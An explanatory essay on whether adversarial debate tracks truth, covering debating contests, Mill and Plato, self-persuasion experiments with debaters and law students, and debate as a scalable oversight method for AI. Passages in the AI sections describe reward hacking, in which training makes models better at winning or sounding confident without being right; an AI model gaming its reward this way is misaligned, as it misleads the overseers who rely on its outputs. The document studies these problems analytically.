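# Adversarial debate and truth: assigned sides, two-sided news and the oversight of AI systems

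## What it means for a debate to track the truth

In an adversarial debate, advocates argue for opposing answers to a question in front of an audience or a judge. Law courts and parliaments rely on this method, schools teach it as a competitive activity, and broadcasters use a loose version when they interview two guests with opposing views. Since 2018, some AI researchers have proposed using debate to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Much of its appeal rests on the hope that the true answer is easier to defend, which may hold in one setting but not another.

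### The parts of a debate

In a school debating contest, the organisers announce a motion, the claim that the debate is about, such as "cities should ban private cars from their centres". They give each team a side, often by lot. The teams choose facts and arguments that suit their side, a judge names a winner, and the winner collects points or a trophy. Settings that look quite unlike a contest can also have a motion, sides, someone who selects the evidence, someone who judges, and a reward for winning.

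In a news item with two guests, the motion is usually the presenter's question. The producer settles the sides by deciding whom to invite, and the guests generally believe what they argue, which a contest does not require. Each guest selects the evidence and has a few minutes at most to present it. Nobody announces a winner. Each viewer judges privately, and most never find out whether they judged well. The rewards are also more diffuse. A guest may gain a following or a second invitation, and the broadcaster gains an audience, but neither reward has to depend on who was right.

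A debate between AI systems is closer to the contest. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which two systems receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and one system's gain is the other's loss. The reward is a number, but it has more lasting consequences than a trophy because developers use it to adjust the systems. The systems will then tend to produce more of whatever the judge tends to favour, wisely or not.

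These parts are worth keeping separate because each can go wrong while the others are sound. A careful judge will still be misled if both advocates leave out the same awkward fact. Two honest advocates cannot fix a motion that offers a choice between two wrong answers. An advocate can also mislead without saying anything false, through selective evidence, which means presenting only the true facts that favour one side.

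A debate also affects both the people who argue and the people who listen. It serves the debaters well if building and defending a case leaves them better informed and more willing to change their minds, rather than just more attached to the side they defended. It serves the listeners well if they end up nearer the truth than they began. A debate can help one group without helping the other. A barrister may talk herself into believing a guilty client, while the jury hears both barristers and convicts him. Or a student may come to understand both sides of a tax reform but persuade the audience of something false about it. People who praise or condemn debate in general often have only one of these effects in mind.

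### Mill's case and Plato's worry

The classic argument for letting people contest opinions is in the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that an opinion society silences may be true, and that anyone who denies this assumes they cannot be mistaken. If the opinion is false, it may still contain a part of the truth that the prevailing view lacks. Even where the prevailing view is the whole truth, people who never hear anyone contest it will hold it as a prejudice, with little sense of its grounds, and in time they will forget its meaning and keep only the words. As Mill writes, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He assumes that people can correct their errors of judgement, but only if somebody keeps presenting them with objections.

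Mill's admirers sometimes leave out the conditions he attached to his defence of debate. He thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and defend them in earnest, not just from their own teachers. A contest that assigns sides by lot does not meet this condition, although Mill would accept an invented opponent, armed by "the most skilful devil's advocate", where no real one exists. He made an exception for mathematics, where "all the argument is on one side". He also conceded that free discussion often makes partisans more sectarian, but thought it benefits "the calmer and more disinterested bystander". He therefore expected debate to do more for listeners than for arguers, an observation about human nature that he offers without much evidence. The chapter claims little about any single debate. Mill is arguing against the suppression of opinions over the life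 of a society, and all of his argument could be true even if the better-supported side often lost individual debates.

In Plato's *Gorgias* (W. R. M. Lamb's 1925 translation), the rhetoric teacher Gorgias describes his art as the power to persuade judges in court and citizens in the Assembly. Socrates gets him to agree that learning and believing are different, since a belief can be false and knowledge cannot. They also agree that a speaker in court produces belief without knowledge, because nobody could teach a crowd such important matters in so short a time. Gorgias boasts that an orator would beat a doctor if they competed before the Assembly for the post of physician. Socrates replies that the orator would be more convincing than the doctor only if the audience was also ignorant of medicine. He then classes rhetoric with cookery as a branch of flattery, and calls it a knack rather than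 an art.

Gorgias can partly defend himself by pointing out that he used to visit patients with his brother, a doctor, and talk them into treatment they had refused. His persuasion did some good, but only because a doctor had already worked out what the patient needed. The contest before the Assembly is harder to defend because the crowd has to work out from the speeches who knows medicine. A follower of Mill would point out that the doctor is present and free to expose the orator's mistakes. Whether that is enough depends on how often the doctor wins such contests.

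### Truth advantage

The truth advantage of a form of debate is how much more often a side wins when it is right than when it is wrong, with skill and resources equal. If the two sides are otherwise interchangeable and the right side wins 60% of the time, a side wins 60% of its debates when it is right and 40% when it is wrong, so the truth advantage is 20 percentage points. Skill has to be equal because if one debater beats the other four times out of five whichever side she takes, a single verdict mostly shows who the better debater is. An experimenter can address this by repeating the debate with the sides swapped.

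Suppose 100 debates like this are held on 100 different claims, half of them true. The side defending the claim wins 30 of the 50 debates in which the claim is true and 20 of the 50 in which it is false. Of those 50 wins, 30 are for true claims, so a listener who gave a claim a 50% chance of being true, and then learned only that the side defending it won, should raise that to 60%.

Now suppose the listener has good reason to be 90% confident in each of 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true and 100 false. The claim's side loses 360 of the debates over true claims (40% of 900) and 60 of those over false ones (60% of 100). Of these 420 defeats, 360 are of true claims, so a defeat should lower the listener's confidence only to about 86%. Someone who drops a well-supported belief because its defender lost one debate is giving the verdict far too much weight.

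Both results follow from one rule. If the right side wins with probability *w*, a verdict for a claim multiplies the odds on that claim by *w*/(1 − *w*), and a verdict against it divides them by the same number. At 60% the number is 1.5, so a verdict against a claim with odds of 9 to 1 lowers them to 6 to 1. The table applies the rule to other values.

| How often the right side wins | A claim held at 50%, after its side wins | A claim held at 90%, after its side loses |
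|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 93% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 60% | 60% | 86% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |

If the right side wins 50% of the time, the truth advantage is zero and the verdict carries no information. Below 50%, a win for a claim is a reason to doubt it. Suppose the right side wins only 40% of the time, and a listener starts out 50% confident in the claim that wins. A listener who knows the win rate will lower that confidence to 40%, but one who assumes that winners are usually right will raise it, for example to 60%.

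Repeating a debate helps, within limits. If each verdict has a 60% chance of being correct, it takes six in a row against a claim to lower confidence in it from 90% to below 50%, assuming the debates' errors are independent. Six debates with similar judges, the same arguments and the same omissions may provide little more evidence than one.

The assumption that the sides are interchangeable often fails as well. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a study of how oversight fares as AI systems grow more capable, acknowledges that debaters may argue some positions better than others regardless of which are true. Say the proposing side wins 70% of the time when it is right and 50% when it is wrong. The truth advantage is still 20 points, but a loss for the proposers is now stronger evidence than a win, because they have the easier case. If a claim starts with a 50% probability of being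 true, a win raises that to only about 58%, whereas a loss lowers it to 37.5%.

A judge's record of correct verdicts can be a poor guide to whether debate tracks the truth. Suppose 95% of motions are true and a judge sides with the proposers 95% of the time, regardless of the arguments. The judge will be right in about 90% of the debates, but the truth advantage is zero. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, make a similar point about AI systems with a deliberately absurd scheme in which the system picks its own answer and the judge always believes it. If the system is already mostly truthful, the judge will be highly accurate even though the scheme provides no oversight.

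They propose to measure something close to truth advantage instead. A system argues for the true answer on one occasion and the false answer on another, and each time the judge estimates the probability that the answer argued for is correct. The measure is the natural logarithm of the true answer's probability minus that of the false answer's. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 and the false answer 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to one, because they come from separate occasions. A positive difference means that the system is more persuasive when it argues for the truth, though in this example its argument for the false answer is also fairly persuasive.

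For questions without a yes-or-no answer, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) uses "debate error", the distance between the answer a debate reaches and the true one. All these measures can be applied directly only when someone already knows the right answer independently of the debate. A news audience gives no official verdict, so researchers have to measure what viewers believe before and after watching.

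Irving and colleagues rest their proposal on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, the truth advantage is positive. They say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

### Some vocabulary from AI

A large language model is an AI model trained on a great deal of text to perform language tasks, such as answering questions or writing summaries. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves by some measure. After a long first stage of training on bulk text, developers usually refine the model by reinforcement learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes as rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones.

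For a mathematical problem or a piece of code, a program can often check the result and determine the reward. For most other work, developers have relied on people's judgements of the output, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because people are slow and expensive, developers also train a reward model to predict what a person would have preferred, or use another language model to grade the output. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a study of ways to limit reward hacking, describes a growing body of work that uses learned models as evaluators.

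Reward hacking is gaining more reward in training without doing the intended task better. For example, if raters of medical summaries tend to prefer confident ones, training will push the model towards confidence, whether or not the summaries become more accurate. Reward models, which are meant to predict people's preferences, add errors of their own. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a paper on AI systems that do research with search tools, notes that optimising too hard against a reward model can make the output worse in the judgement of those same people. In a debate the reward is the verdict, so training strengthens whatever wins. If the truth advantage is positive, that includes being right. Otherwise, training may only make the systems better at winning.

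Scalable oversight is the search for ways a weaker overseer can supervise a more capable AI system. Such methods are needed because human feedback works only when the human can tell good output from bad. A rater who cannot follow a proof will reward proofs that look right. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues distinguish between using such a method to supply the reward in training, so that honesty becomes the system's best strategy, and using it to help a person catch a false answer from a system already in use. A protocol could be good at one and poor at the other, because the first depends on how debate changes the arguer and the second on how it helps the listener. The evidence so far comes from theory and experiments, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

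## What school and university debating rewards

School and university contests have written rules for almost every part of a debate, including how a judge should choose the winner. These rules make it fairly easy to work out what debaters are rewarded for and whether being right helps them win.

### From the motion to the ballot

The World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC) use the British Parliamentary format, in which four teams of two debate each motion. Two teams, the government, argue for it, and the other two, the opposition, argue against it. Under WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), a group of senior judges sets the motion for each round and announces it 15 minutes before the speeches begin, along with a draw that gives every team a room and a side. Teams argue the side they are given whatever they think of the motion, and organisers word motions so that both sides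 have something to say, as Aktar, Üzelgün and colleagues explain in *An Overview and Comparison of Contemporary Debate Formats*.

During those 15 minutes, partners may talk only to each other and may not look anything up online. The first government speaker then defines the debate. If the motion is to privatise education, for example, she might say that her side would turn all universities into independent companies. The sides alternate, and each of the eight speakers has seven minutes. After the first minute of each speech and before the last, opponents may stand and offer a comment or question of up to 15 seconds, and the speaker should accept at least one. Later speakers rebut what they have heard and add their own arguments, until the final speaker on each side sums up. The judges rank the teams from first to fourth and award them three, two, one or no points.

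WUDC tells judges to rank teams by how persuasive they were. It defines a persuasive argument as one that gives plausible reasons for thinking a claim true and important, and explains them clearly and forcefully. Judges should imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter" who follows the news, has no prior view of the motion and sees through fallacies. They should set aside their specialist knowledge and opinions, and should not credit a team merely for making clever arguments or a lot of them. But they should give at least some credit to any argument that is not wildly implausible or contradictory, unless an opponent successfully rebuts it.

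Suppose a speaker in a debate about prisons claims that open prisons halve reoffending. One of the judges is a criminologist who knows that the best studies found a much smaller effect. She is supposed to credit the claim anyway if it would sound plausible to a newspaper reader and no opponent challenges it. The opponents had 15 minutes to prepare and no internet, so they may not know about the studies.

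Some American school contests go further. The *General Debate Judge Guide*, which one tournament gave its judges, tells them to treat an unanswered ("dropped") argument as true even if they disagree with it. The guide's reason is that students choose neither the topic nor their side, so the opposing team is responsible for pointing out their mistakes. A judge who corrected one team would be doing the other team's work, and the result would depend on what that judge happened to know. The rule is fair to the competitors, but it means that judges accept any error the opposing team misses.

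Fairness also limits how much being right can help a team win. If the right side won 75% of debates between equal teams, a team that drew the wrong side would have a one in four chance of winning and could reasonably complain that the draw was unfair. Organisers avoid this by picking motions that either side can win, so contests mostly leave out questions with lopsided evidence. Those questions would make it easiest to find out whether the right side tends to win.

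### How the formats differ

The National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2026) sets the rules for three formats common in American schools. In each, competitors argue both for and against the same motion during a tournament, a practice known as switch-side debating.

Policy debate uses one motion about government policy for the whole school year. Teams have months to research it, and debaters who read evidence from a computer must promptly give their opponents a copy. This format favours students who have read widely and have an answer ready for whatever the other side brings up. In Lincoln-Douglas debate, two students argue against each other on a question of values, such as whether caution matters more than innovation, so each has to defend a standard for judging the question as well as an answer to it.

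Public Forum debate is designed for less expert judges and rewards plain explanation more than technical detail. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Public Forum Debate Ballot* calls for arguments that are clear to a "non-specialist citizen judge", and neither side may offer a detailed plan for carrying out a policy. British Parliamentary debate gives speakers little time to prepare, so it favours general knowledge and quick thinking.

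John Ehrett, an attorney who debated at school and university, gives a more negative account in an essay for Athwart. As he remembers it, the debater who was best at citing think tanks the listener had heard of usually won policy rounds. Lincoln-Douglas debaters put forward rival values with no common standard for choosing between them, so judges fell back on poise and fluency. In parliamentary debate, nothing stopped a speaker from making up facts. These are one competitor's memories, and his complaint about values goes too far, since a debater can show that an opponent's standard leads to conclusions the opponent would reject. But his complaint about invented facts is plausible, because the rules stop both teams from looking anything up.

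In policy debate, a judge can vote for the team with the better case even if the other team spoke better. The judge names a winning team and also gives each debater points for speaking. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Policy Debate Ballot* (2014) has a box for a "low-point win", in which the winners received fewer speaking points than the losers.

### What it costs to admit doubt

The ballot does not record how confident a debater is or should be. Suppose a student has to defend the motion that a congestion charge would cut her city's traffic by a tenth within a year, and after reading what she can find, she thinks this is 70% likely. Telling the judge so gains her nothing, and her opponents can quote her admission that there is a 30% chance she is wrong. She may concede a small point to seem reasonable, but she will choose it for its effect on the judge.

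Now suppose that her teacher scores her with a squared-error rule instead. She reports a probability, and the teacher waits a year to see what happens to the traffic. The outcome counts as 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false, and her penalty is the square of the difference between the outcome and her report. If she reports 0.7, the penalty is 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false. Provided that 70% is the right probability, the average is

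0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

If she claims to be certain that the charge will work, her penalty is 0 when she is right and 1 when she is wrong, for an average of 0.30. If she had drawn the other side and claimed to be certain that it would fail, her average penalty would be 0.70.

More generally, someone who believes a claim with probability *p* and reports *r* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². The first term comes from her uncertainty about the answer and is the same whatever she reports. The second comes from reporting something other than her belief, and it is zero only when *r* equals *p*. A debater faces no such penalty for misreporting her belief, and she has to sound sure of whichever side she drew.

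Contests could not simply switch to this rule, because it works only for questions that events will eventually settle, and most motions are about what a government should do or which value should come first. A coach could still use it on the factual claims inside a motion, by asking debaters to write down privately how likely each one is to be true.

### The dispute over arguing both sides

Theodore Roosevelt disliked assigned sides for a different reason. In his *Autobiography* (1913), he wrote that he was glad he had stayed out of such debates at college. He accepted that lawyers must argue whichever side they are given. But he wanted colleges to turn out young men with ardent convictions on the side of the right, and he thought these contests taught them to treat their convictions as irrelevant to their arguments.

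The quarrel sharpened in 1954, when the national topic for American college debaters was whether the United States should recognise the Communist government of China. Some colleges refused to let their students argue for recognition. Richard Murphy, a professor of speech, argued against switching sides in *The Ethics of Debating Both Sides* (1957). He held that a public statement is a public commitment, so students should study a question and decide where they stand before speaking on it. Dennis Day answered in the 1960s that democratic decisions need the strongest case for every position, so making the case for a view one rejects can be a duty. Mill's view is compatible with parts of both positions, since he preferred sincere advocates but would accept a devil's advocate.

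Ronald Greene and Darrin Hicks returned to the episode in *Lost Convictions* (2005). They argued that switch-side debating taught students to separate what they said from what they believed and to give their loyalty to the process of debate instead. They connected this to Cold War ideas about the model American citizen. Casey Harrigan, a debate coach, defended the practice a few years later as a guard against dogmatism, because it makes students try out a position before committing to it.

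Roosevelt had feared that debating would leave students with too little conviction. In October 2019 the philosopher Jonathan Ellis and the law student Francesca Hovagimian raised the opposite worry, that it would leave them too certain, in a New York Times article that The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *Are school debate competitions bad for our political discourse?* They argue that a team assigned a side starts from its conclusion and works backwards, collecting whatever supports it and explaining away whatever does not. In their view, debaters listen for weaknesses to attack rather than for reasons to change their minds, and schools present this as a model of good thinking by honouring the students who do it best. They quote the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's complaint that school debate puts "the goal of persuasion above the goal of truth".

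They concede that preparing both sides can show a student that there is more to an opposing view than she expected. Their critics Steiner and Panetta, of the University of Georgia, build on this point in *Policy Debate Training*. They argue that the essay looks only at the tournament and ignores the months of research and team meetings behind it. Drawing on Star Muir's 1993 defence of switch-side debating, they say that students who know they will soon have to argue the other side learn to take it seriously, whereas students who always argued one side would come to identify with it. They add that teams often have more options than yes or no. A policy team assigned to oppose the legalisation of recreational drugs may propose a different way of legalising them, so that the two teams agree on much of the issue.

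In *In Defense of Debate*, Rusk and Razzak admit that debaters speak too fast and that they claim every policy leads to nuclear war. They defend arguing both sides as a form of red-teaming, the military practice of having someone play the enemy to expose weaknesses in a plan. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, blames partisan politics on self-serving bias, which affects people whether or not they have debated. It points out that Ellis and Hovagimian list politicians who used to debate but give no evidence that these politicians reason more one-sidedly than those who did not.

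That last objection is strong against the claim about politics, although Ethics Unwrapped offers no data either for its claim that debating teaches open-mindedness. On the contest itself, one camp is mostly describing a single round and the other a whole season. Within a round, the rules do reward working backwards from a conclusion. Over a season, a student who has argued both sides will have met the best evidence for each, which most people haven't done for a political question. But she may never have had to decide which body of evidence is stronger, because a contest leaves that judgement to someone else. Building two good cases is still useful preparation for making it.

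### What studies of debaters have measured

The most careful study is of the Boston Debate League, which supports policy debate teams in the city's public schools. In *Resolved*, Schueler and Larned (2024) followed 3,515 students who debated at some point between 2007 and 2017. Debaters choose to join, and they already had better reading scores and attendance than their classmates, so the researchers compared each student's results in debating years with that student's results in other years. Reading scores were higher in debating years by 13% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread), which the researchers put at about two-thirds of a typical year's learning. The gain was 24% of a standard deviation for students who had been the weakest readers in elementary school, and 10% for the strongest.

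Comparing students with themselves controls for lasting differences between those who debate and those who don't, such as family background, but not for other changes in the year a student starts debating. A 15-year-old who becomes interested in politics might join the team and also start reading more, which would have raised her scores anyway. Schueler and Larned reply that maths scores barely moved, and that the gains were larger in comprehension and analysis than in grammar and vocabulary. This is evidence against a general burst of effort, but weaker evidence against a new interest in reading. They also found much the same result after excluding students who began debating in ninth grade, when many would also have been changing schools. Their largest estimate, a gain of 36% of a standard deviation for those who debated for five years, is based on only 14 students.

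A student finishes school only once, so the researchers had to study graduation and college enrollment by comparing debaters with similar students at schools that had no team. About 80% of debaters graduated within five years, compared with 68% of the other students, and 53% went on to college, compared with 41%. Schueler and Larned say that selection could explain some or all of these differences. The students at the other schools never had the chance to volunteer for debate, and volunteers may be more ambitious in ways that school records don't show. A Chicago study by Mezuk and colleagues (2011), which Steiner and Panetta cite, also found that debaters were more likely to graduate, after adjusting for demographic and risk factors, but selection could explain some or all of that difference too.

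In 1999 Allen and colleagues pooled studies of critical thinking and communication training, including public speaking classes and competitive speech and debate. Training correlated with critical thinking at 0.18 in studies that followed people over time and 0.20 in studies that compared groups at a single point. Competitive speech and debate had the largest effect. Comparing groups at a single point cannot separate what debating teaches from the ability debaters already had. Following the same people is better, though students would also mature over a year without debating.

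Allen and colleagues describe their result as a 44% increase in critical thinking ability, which sounds larger than it is. The figure comes from a standard way of converting a correlation, here 0.18, into percentages. If half of all the people studied count as good critical thinkers, that half would include 59% of those with training and 41% of those without. 59% is 44% larger than 41%, but this does not mean that any individual's thinking improved by 44%.

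Neither the Boston study nor the 1999 analysis measured debaters' calibration or whether their beliefs became more accurate. A well-calibrated person's confidence matches their results, so about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen. A student's reading and critical thinking scores could improve while the student became more overconfident. Schueler and Larned call for research on whether debaters get better at seeing other people's perspectives and at telling fact from opinion. Researchers could test calibration by asking debaters and similar non-debaters for probabilities on questions with known answers, before and after a season, and scoring them by squared error. The closest existing work is an experiment on what debaters believe after they learn their side, which concerns how arguing affects the person arguing.

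### Ethics bowl

Ellis and Hovagimian recommend a different contest, the ethics bowl, which began in American colleges in 1993 and reached high schools around 2012. A team receives a question, such as when the use of military drones is morally permissible, and presents whatever answer its members agree on. The other team and a panel of judges then raise problems with that answer, and the presenting team responds. The two teams may turn out to agree. The judges favor the team that did better at explaining its reasoning, responding to questions and advancing everyone's understanding of the issue.

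A team in this contest can admit a weak point in its answer without betraying its side, and it may earn credit for addressing it openly, so it has less reason to hide doubt than in a conventional round. But Rusk and Razzak suspect that letting teams choose their answers would produce an echo chamber, in which the winning arguments match the preferences of the judges and participants.

The worry has some force because a lottery gives each team an equal chance of getting the side a judge favours, and switching sides evens out the luck over a tournament. A team that picks its own answer can pick the one it expects the judges to like. It would then still be working backwards, but from the panel's opinion instead of a coin toss. Neither pair of authors offers data on how often this happens, and Ellis and Hovagimian don't show that students who take part in ethics bowls change their minds more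 readily than debaters do.

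## What arguing an assigned side does to the arguer

A student assigned to argue for a motion may believe in it by the time she speaks. This shift in belief towards the assigned side is called self-persuasion. If it is common and lasting, Ellis and Hovagimian have good reason to worry about school debating, because students' beliefs would then depend partly on which side a coin toss gave them.

### Experiments at debating tournaments

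Most people who argue for a living have some choice about their side. Someone may become a prosecutor because she already tends to think suspects are guilty, so if a survey found that prosecutors believed in guilt more often than defence lawyers did, that would not show that arguing had changed anyone's mind. Assigning sides by lottery removes this problem, because the two groups will hold much the same views beforehand, and a gap that opens between them later must come from the assignment and what followed it. Researchers can detect the bias without knowing the right answer, because if one group thinks a claim 60% likely on average and the other 50%, at least one of them is wrong.

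A public lottery also rules out the possibility that debaters are persuaded by the assignment itself. In a laboratory, someone told to argue for a policy may suppose that the experimenter chose it because the evidence supports it, but tournament debaters know that their side was drawn at random.

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) used this at four international tournaments, two held in person in 2019 and two online during the pandemic. The tournaments followed the British Parliamentary format, and 473 debaters from 58 countries answered surveys on 19 motions. They answered the first survey at the start of the tournament, before they knew the motions. In each round they answered a second after 15 minutes of preparation, just before the first speech, and a third after the hour-long debate, before the judges announced the ranking.

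The surveys measured three things. The first was belief in factual claims that would help one side. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen area. The second was confidence in the case itself. Debaters estimated the probability that the proposition would win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, so that their opinion of their own speaking would not affect the answer. The third was how debaters divided a sum of up to €10 between a neutral charity and one linked to a side of the motion, such as a group campaigning for free movement.

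Debaters could win a cash prize for their answers about facts and confidence. A squared-error rule determined their chance of winning, so they did best by reporting what they really believed.

At the start of the tournament, debaters who would later argue for a motion had the same factual beliefs as those who would argue against it. After 15 minutes of preparation, the two groups' beliefs differed by about 7 percentage points.

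| Gap between proposition and opposition debaters | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the proposition | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence that the proposition wins elsewhere | 5.9 points | 7.9 points (online only) |
| Donation, in steps on a nine-step scale | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.20 |

The gaps in belief and confidence before the debate are each about a quarter of a standard deviation, and they separate two groups that moved in opposite directions. Schwardmann and colleagues compared the debaters with the tournament judges, using the judges' factual beliefs, and conclude that both sides moved equally far. That would mean the average debater moved by three or four points. Donations shifted before the debate only at the in-person tournaments. The researchers suspect that online debaters, who were less supervised, rushed this question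 because it was the last and most complicated.

Hearing the other side for an hour did little to close the gaps, and none of the changes was large enough to rule out chance. Debaters were listening, since the number of opposing arguments they could think of rose from 2.8 to 3.5. For confidence, the fair comparison is among online debaters, whose gap was already 6.9 points before the debate. The study had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the gap in factual beliefs, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement. When online debaters answered factual questions again on the second day, the gap was still 80% as large as it was right after the debates.

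Debate did reduce disagreement along political lines. Before the speeches, debaters whose politics matched the proposition were 4.6 points more inclined to believe facts that helped it. Afterwards, the gap was 1.4 points. Many of the debaters had been arguing against their own politics. The researchers suggest that disagreement persists when a debate gives people a reason to keep defending their position, as it does for an assigned side but not for a political leaning.

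At the online tournaments, the researchers also varied the prize, offering €5 for some questions and €50 for others. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points with the small prize to 5.0 with the large one, which could be due to chance but could also be a real and sizeable effect. The paper's claim that self-persuasion persists when the prize is ten times larger is therefore better supported for factual beliefs than for confidence.

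Results also varied widely between motions. The gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average on the motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, but a few motions showed no gap. An experiment with a single topic could therefore have found a large gap or none.

### Laboratory bargaining and moot courts

Earlier laboratory studies mostly found larger effects. The average effect was 0.87 standard deviations across the seven studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed, compared with 0.18 across their own three measures. Journals may have been more willing to publish large effects, and laboratory researchers may have picked topics on which people change their minds easily.

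One of the first experiments was by Irving Janis and Bert King (1954), who had students take turns giving a talk from a prepared outline while others listened. The speakers changed their opinions more than the listeners on two of three topics. Janis and King noticed that speakers had improvised more on those two topics, and in a follow-up they found that making up a talk changed opinions more than reading one aloud. People seem to be persuaded by arguments they have to work out for themselves.

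Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested whether it matters when people learn their role. Pairs of participants read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. They then had half an hour to agree on a settlement, with legal fees mounting every five minutes. If they failed, a judge's decision would apply. Some learned whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant before reading, and others only after they had read the testimony and predicted the judge's award. Autor's lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), explain the reasoning behind this design, which was that people can više easily take in information in a biased way than change an unbiased estimate they have already made. About 28% of pairs who knew their roles before reading failed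 to settle, compared with 6% of the others.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment. Participants who knew their role first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect. They still count the replication as a success, which is more favourable than the settlement results warrant. The effect on participants' beliefs replicated better, at roughly half its original size.

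These participants were bargaining for themselves, whereas an advocate argues for someone else. In *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, Eigen and Listokin (2012) surveyed students at four American law schools after moot-court competitions, in which law students argue an invented or past case. The students overwhelmingly thought that the law favoured their assigned side. The median student had also spent over 30 hours on the case.

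Arguing an assigned side can bias people quickly. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) had 391 law students act out a Supreme Court hearing about insider trading, in groups with one lawyer for each side and one justice. The students then predicted how the real court would rule. Half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with a fifth of those who had argued against it and 40% of the justices. In five of the six semesters, students had received their roles no more than about 40 minutes earlier. Not every student was necessarily biased, since, as Spamann notes, the 30-point gap between the two sides would also arise if 70% of the students had not changed their views.

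In two semesters, half the students first read a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. The gap was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it. This difference is not clear evidence that the reminder helped, but the samples were too small to rule out a useful effect.

### Biased search, biased weighing and self-deception

An advocate may come to believe in her side because she looks mainly for points in its favour, or because she gives those points too much weight. She may also deceive herself because believing in her side makes her more persuasive.

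Debaters at the tournaments could not look anything up, so they could search only their own memory and imagination. Just before speaking, they could think of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. These estimates are rough because they rest on the assumption that nothing else pushed both the arguments and the beliefs in the same direction. A debater who remembered that she had been looking for arguments on one side could allow for that, so biased search does harm only if she fails to do so. Evidently, most debaters do not allow for it enough.

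Memory may prolong the effect. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* describes an auditor who has argued that a client should keep her firm because she can help the client succeed. When she later reports on whether the client is likely to stay in business, the reasons she gave come to mind more easily than others.

To study how people weigh evidence, researchers need participants who have all seen the same evidence. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2012) gave 149 students a case about money stolen from a company safe, with six pieces of evidence for guilt and six against. Everyone had to read all twelve. Half were told to imagine they were interns for the prosecution and half for the defence, and each had 20 minutes to sketch a speech for that side. They then predicted how real judges would rule. By this point they had finished acting for their side, and their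 only financial incentive was €5 for a correct prediction. Former prosecution interns predicted a conviction 14 percentage points more often than former defence interns, and their average estimate of the probability of guilt was 16 points higher.

The students had also rated each kind of evidence twice, first in an unrelated everyday story before they saw the case, and again later. In one story, they judged how far to trust a bystander who was 95% sure of having seen a particular person bring flowers for a colleague. Engel and Glöckner compared the two sets of ratings and found that students mainly played down evidence that conflicted with their side. The bias persisted in a second experiment with a larger payment, and in a third in which the students were preparing for a plea bargain and an accurate forecast would have helped their own side.

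Hippel and Hoeppner reached a similar result in the motorcycle case, where self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of roles on settlement. Biased weighing is therefore the best-supported explanation when everyone works from the same file. Search probably matters more in a tournament, where debaters must come up with their own material.

The evidence that self-deception is useful is weaker. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to avoid the nervous signs that give liars away. At the tournaments, debaters whose initial beliefs favoured the side they later drew received slightly higher speaking scores, but the result was only marginally significant. Eigen and Listokin found the opposite pattern in moot courts, where writing instructors rated the more overconfident students lower. This may be because weak students are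 both overconfident and poor advocates. Even firm evidence that belief helps a speaker would not show that people acquire the belief for that purpose.

### The argumentative theory of reasoning

The psychologist Hugo Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber treat self-persuasion as a by-product. In a 2011 article, they argued that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with others, which requires speakers to find reasons that will convince people and listeners to decide whether to accept them.

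On this view, bias in a speaker is useful, because points for the other side do not help convince anyone. A speaker can also start with weak arguments, since listeners will soon point out which ones need work. If this view is right, listeners will be more careful than speakers, because otherwise others would constantly mislead them. People will therefore reason badly alone, where nobody corrects their bias, and much better in a group that disagrees and wants the right answer.

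The best-known evidence comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Solvers must pick the cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most people choose the E alone or the E and the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students solved the puzzle alone, compared with about three-quarters of small groups that discussed it.

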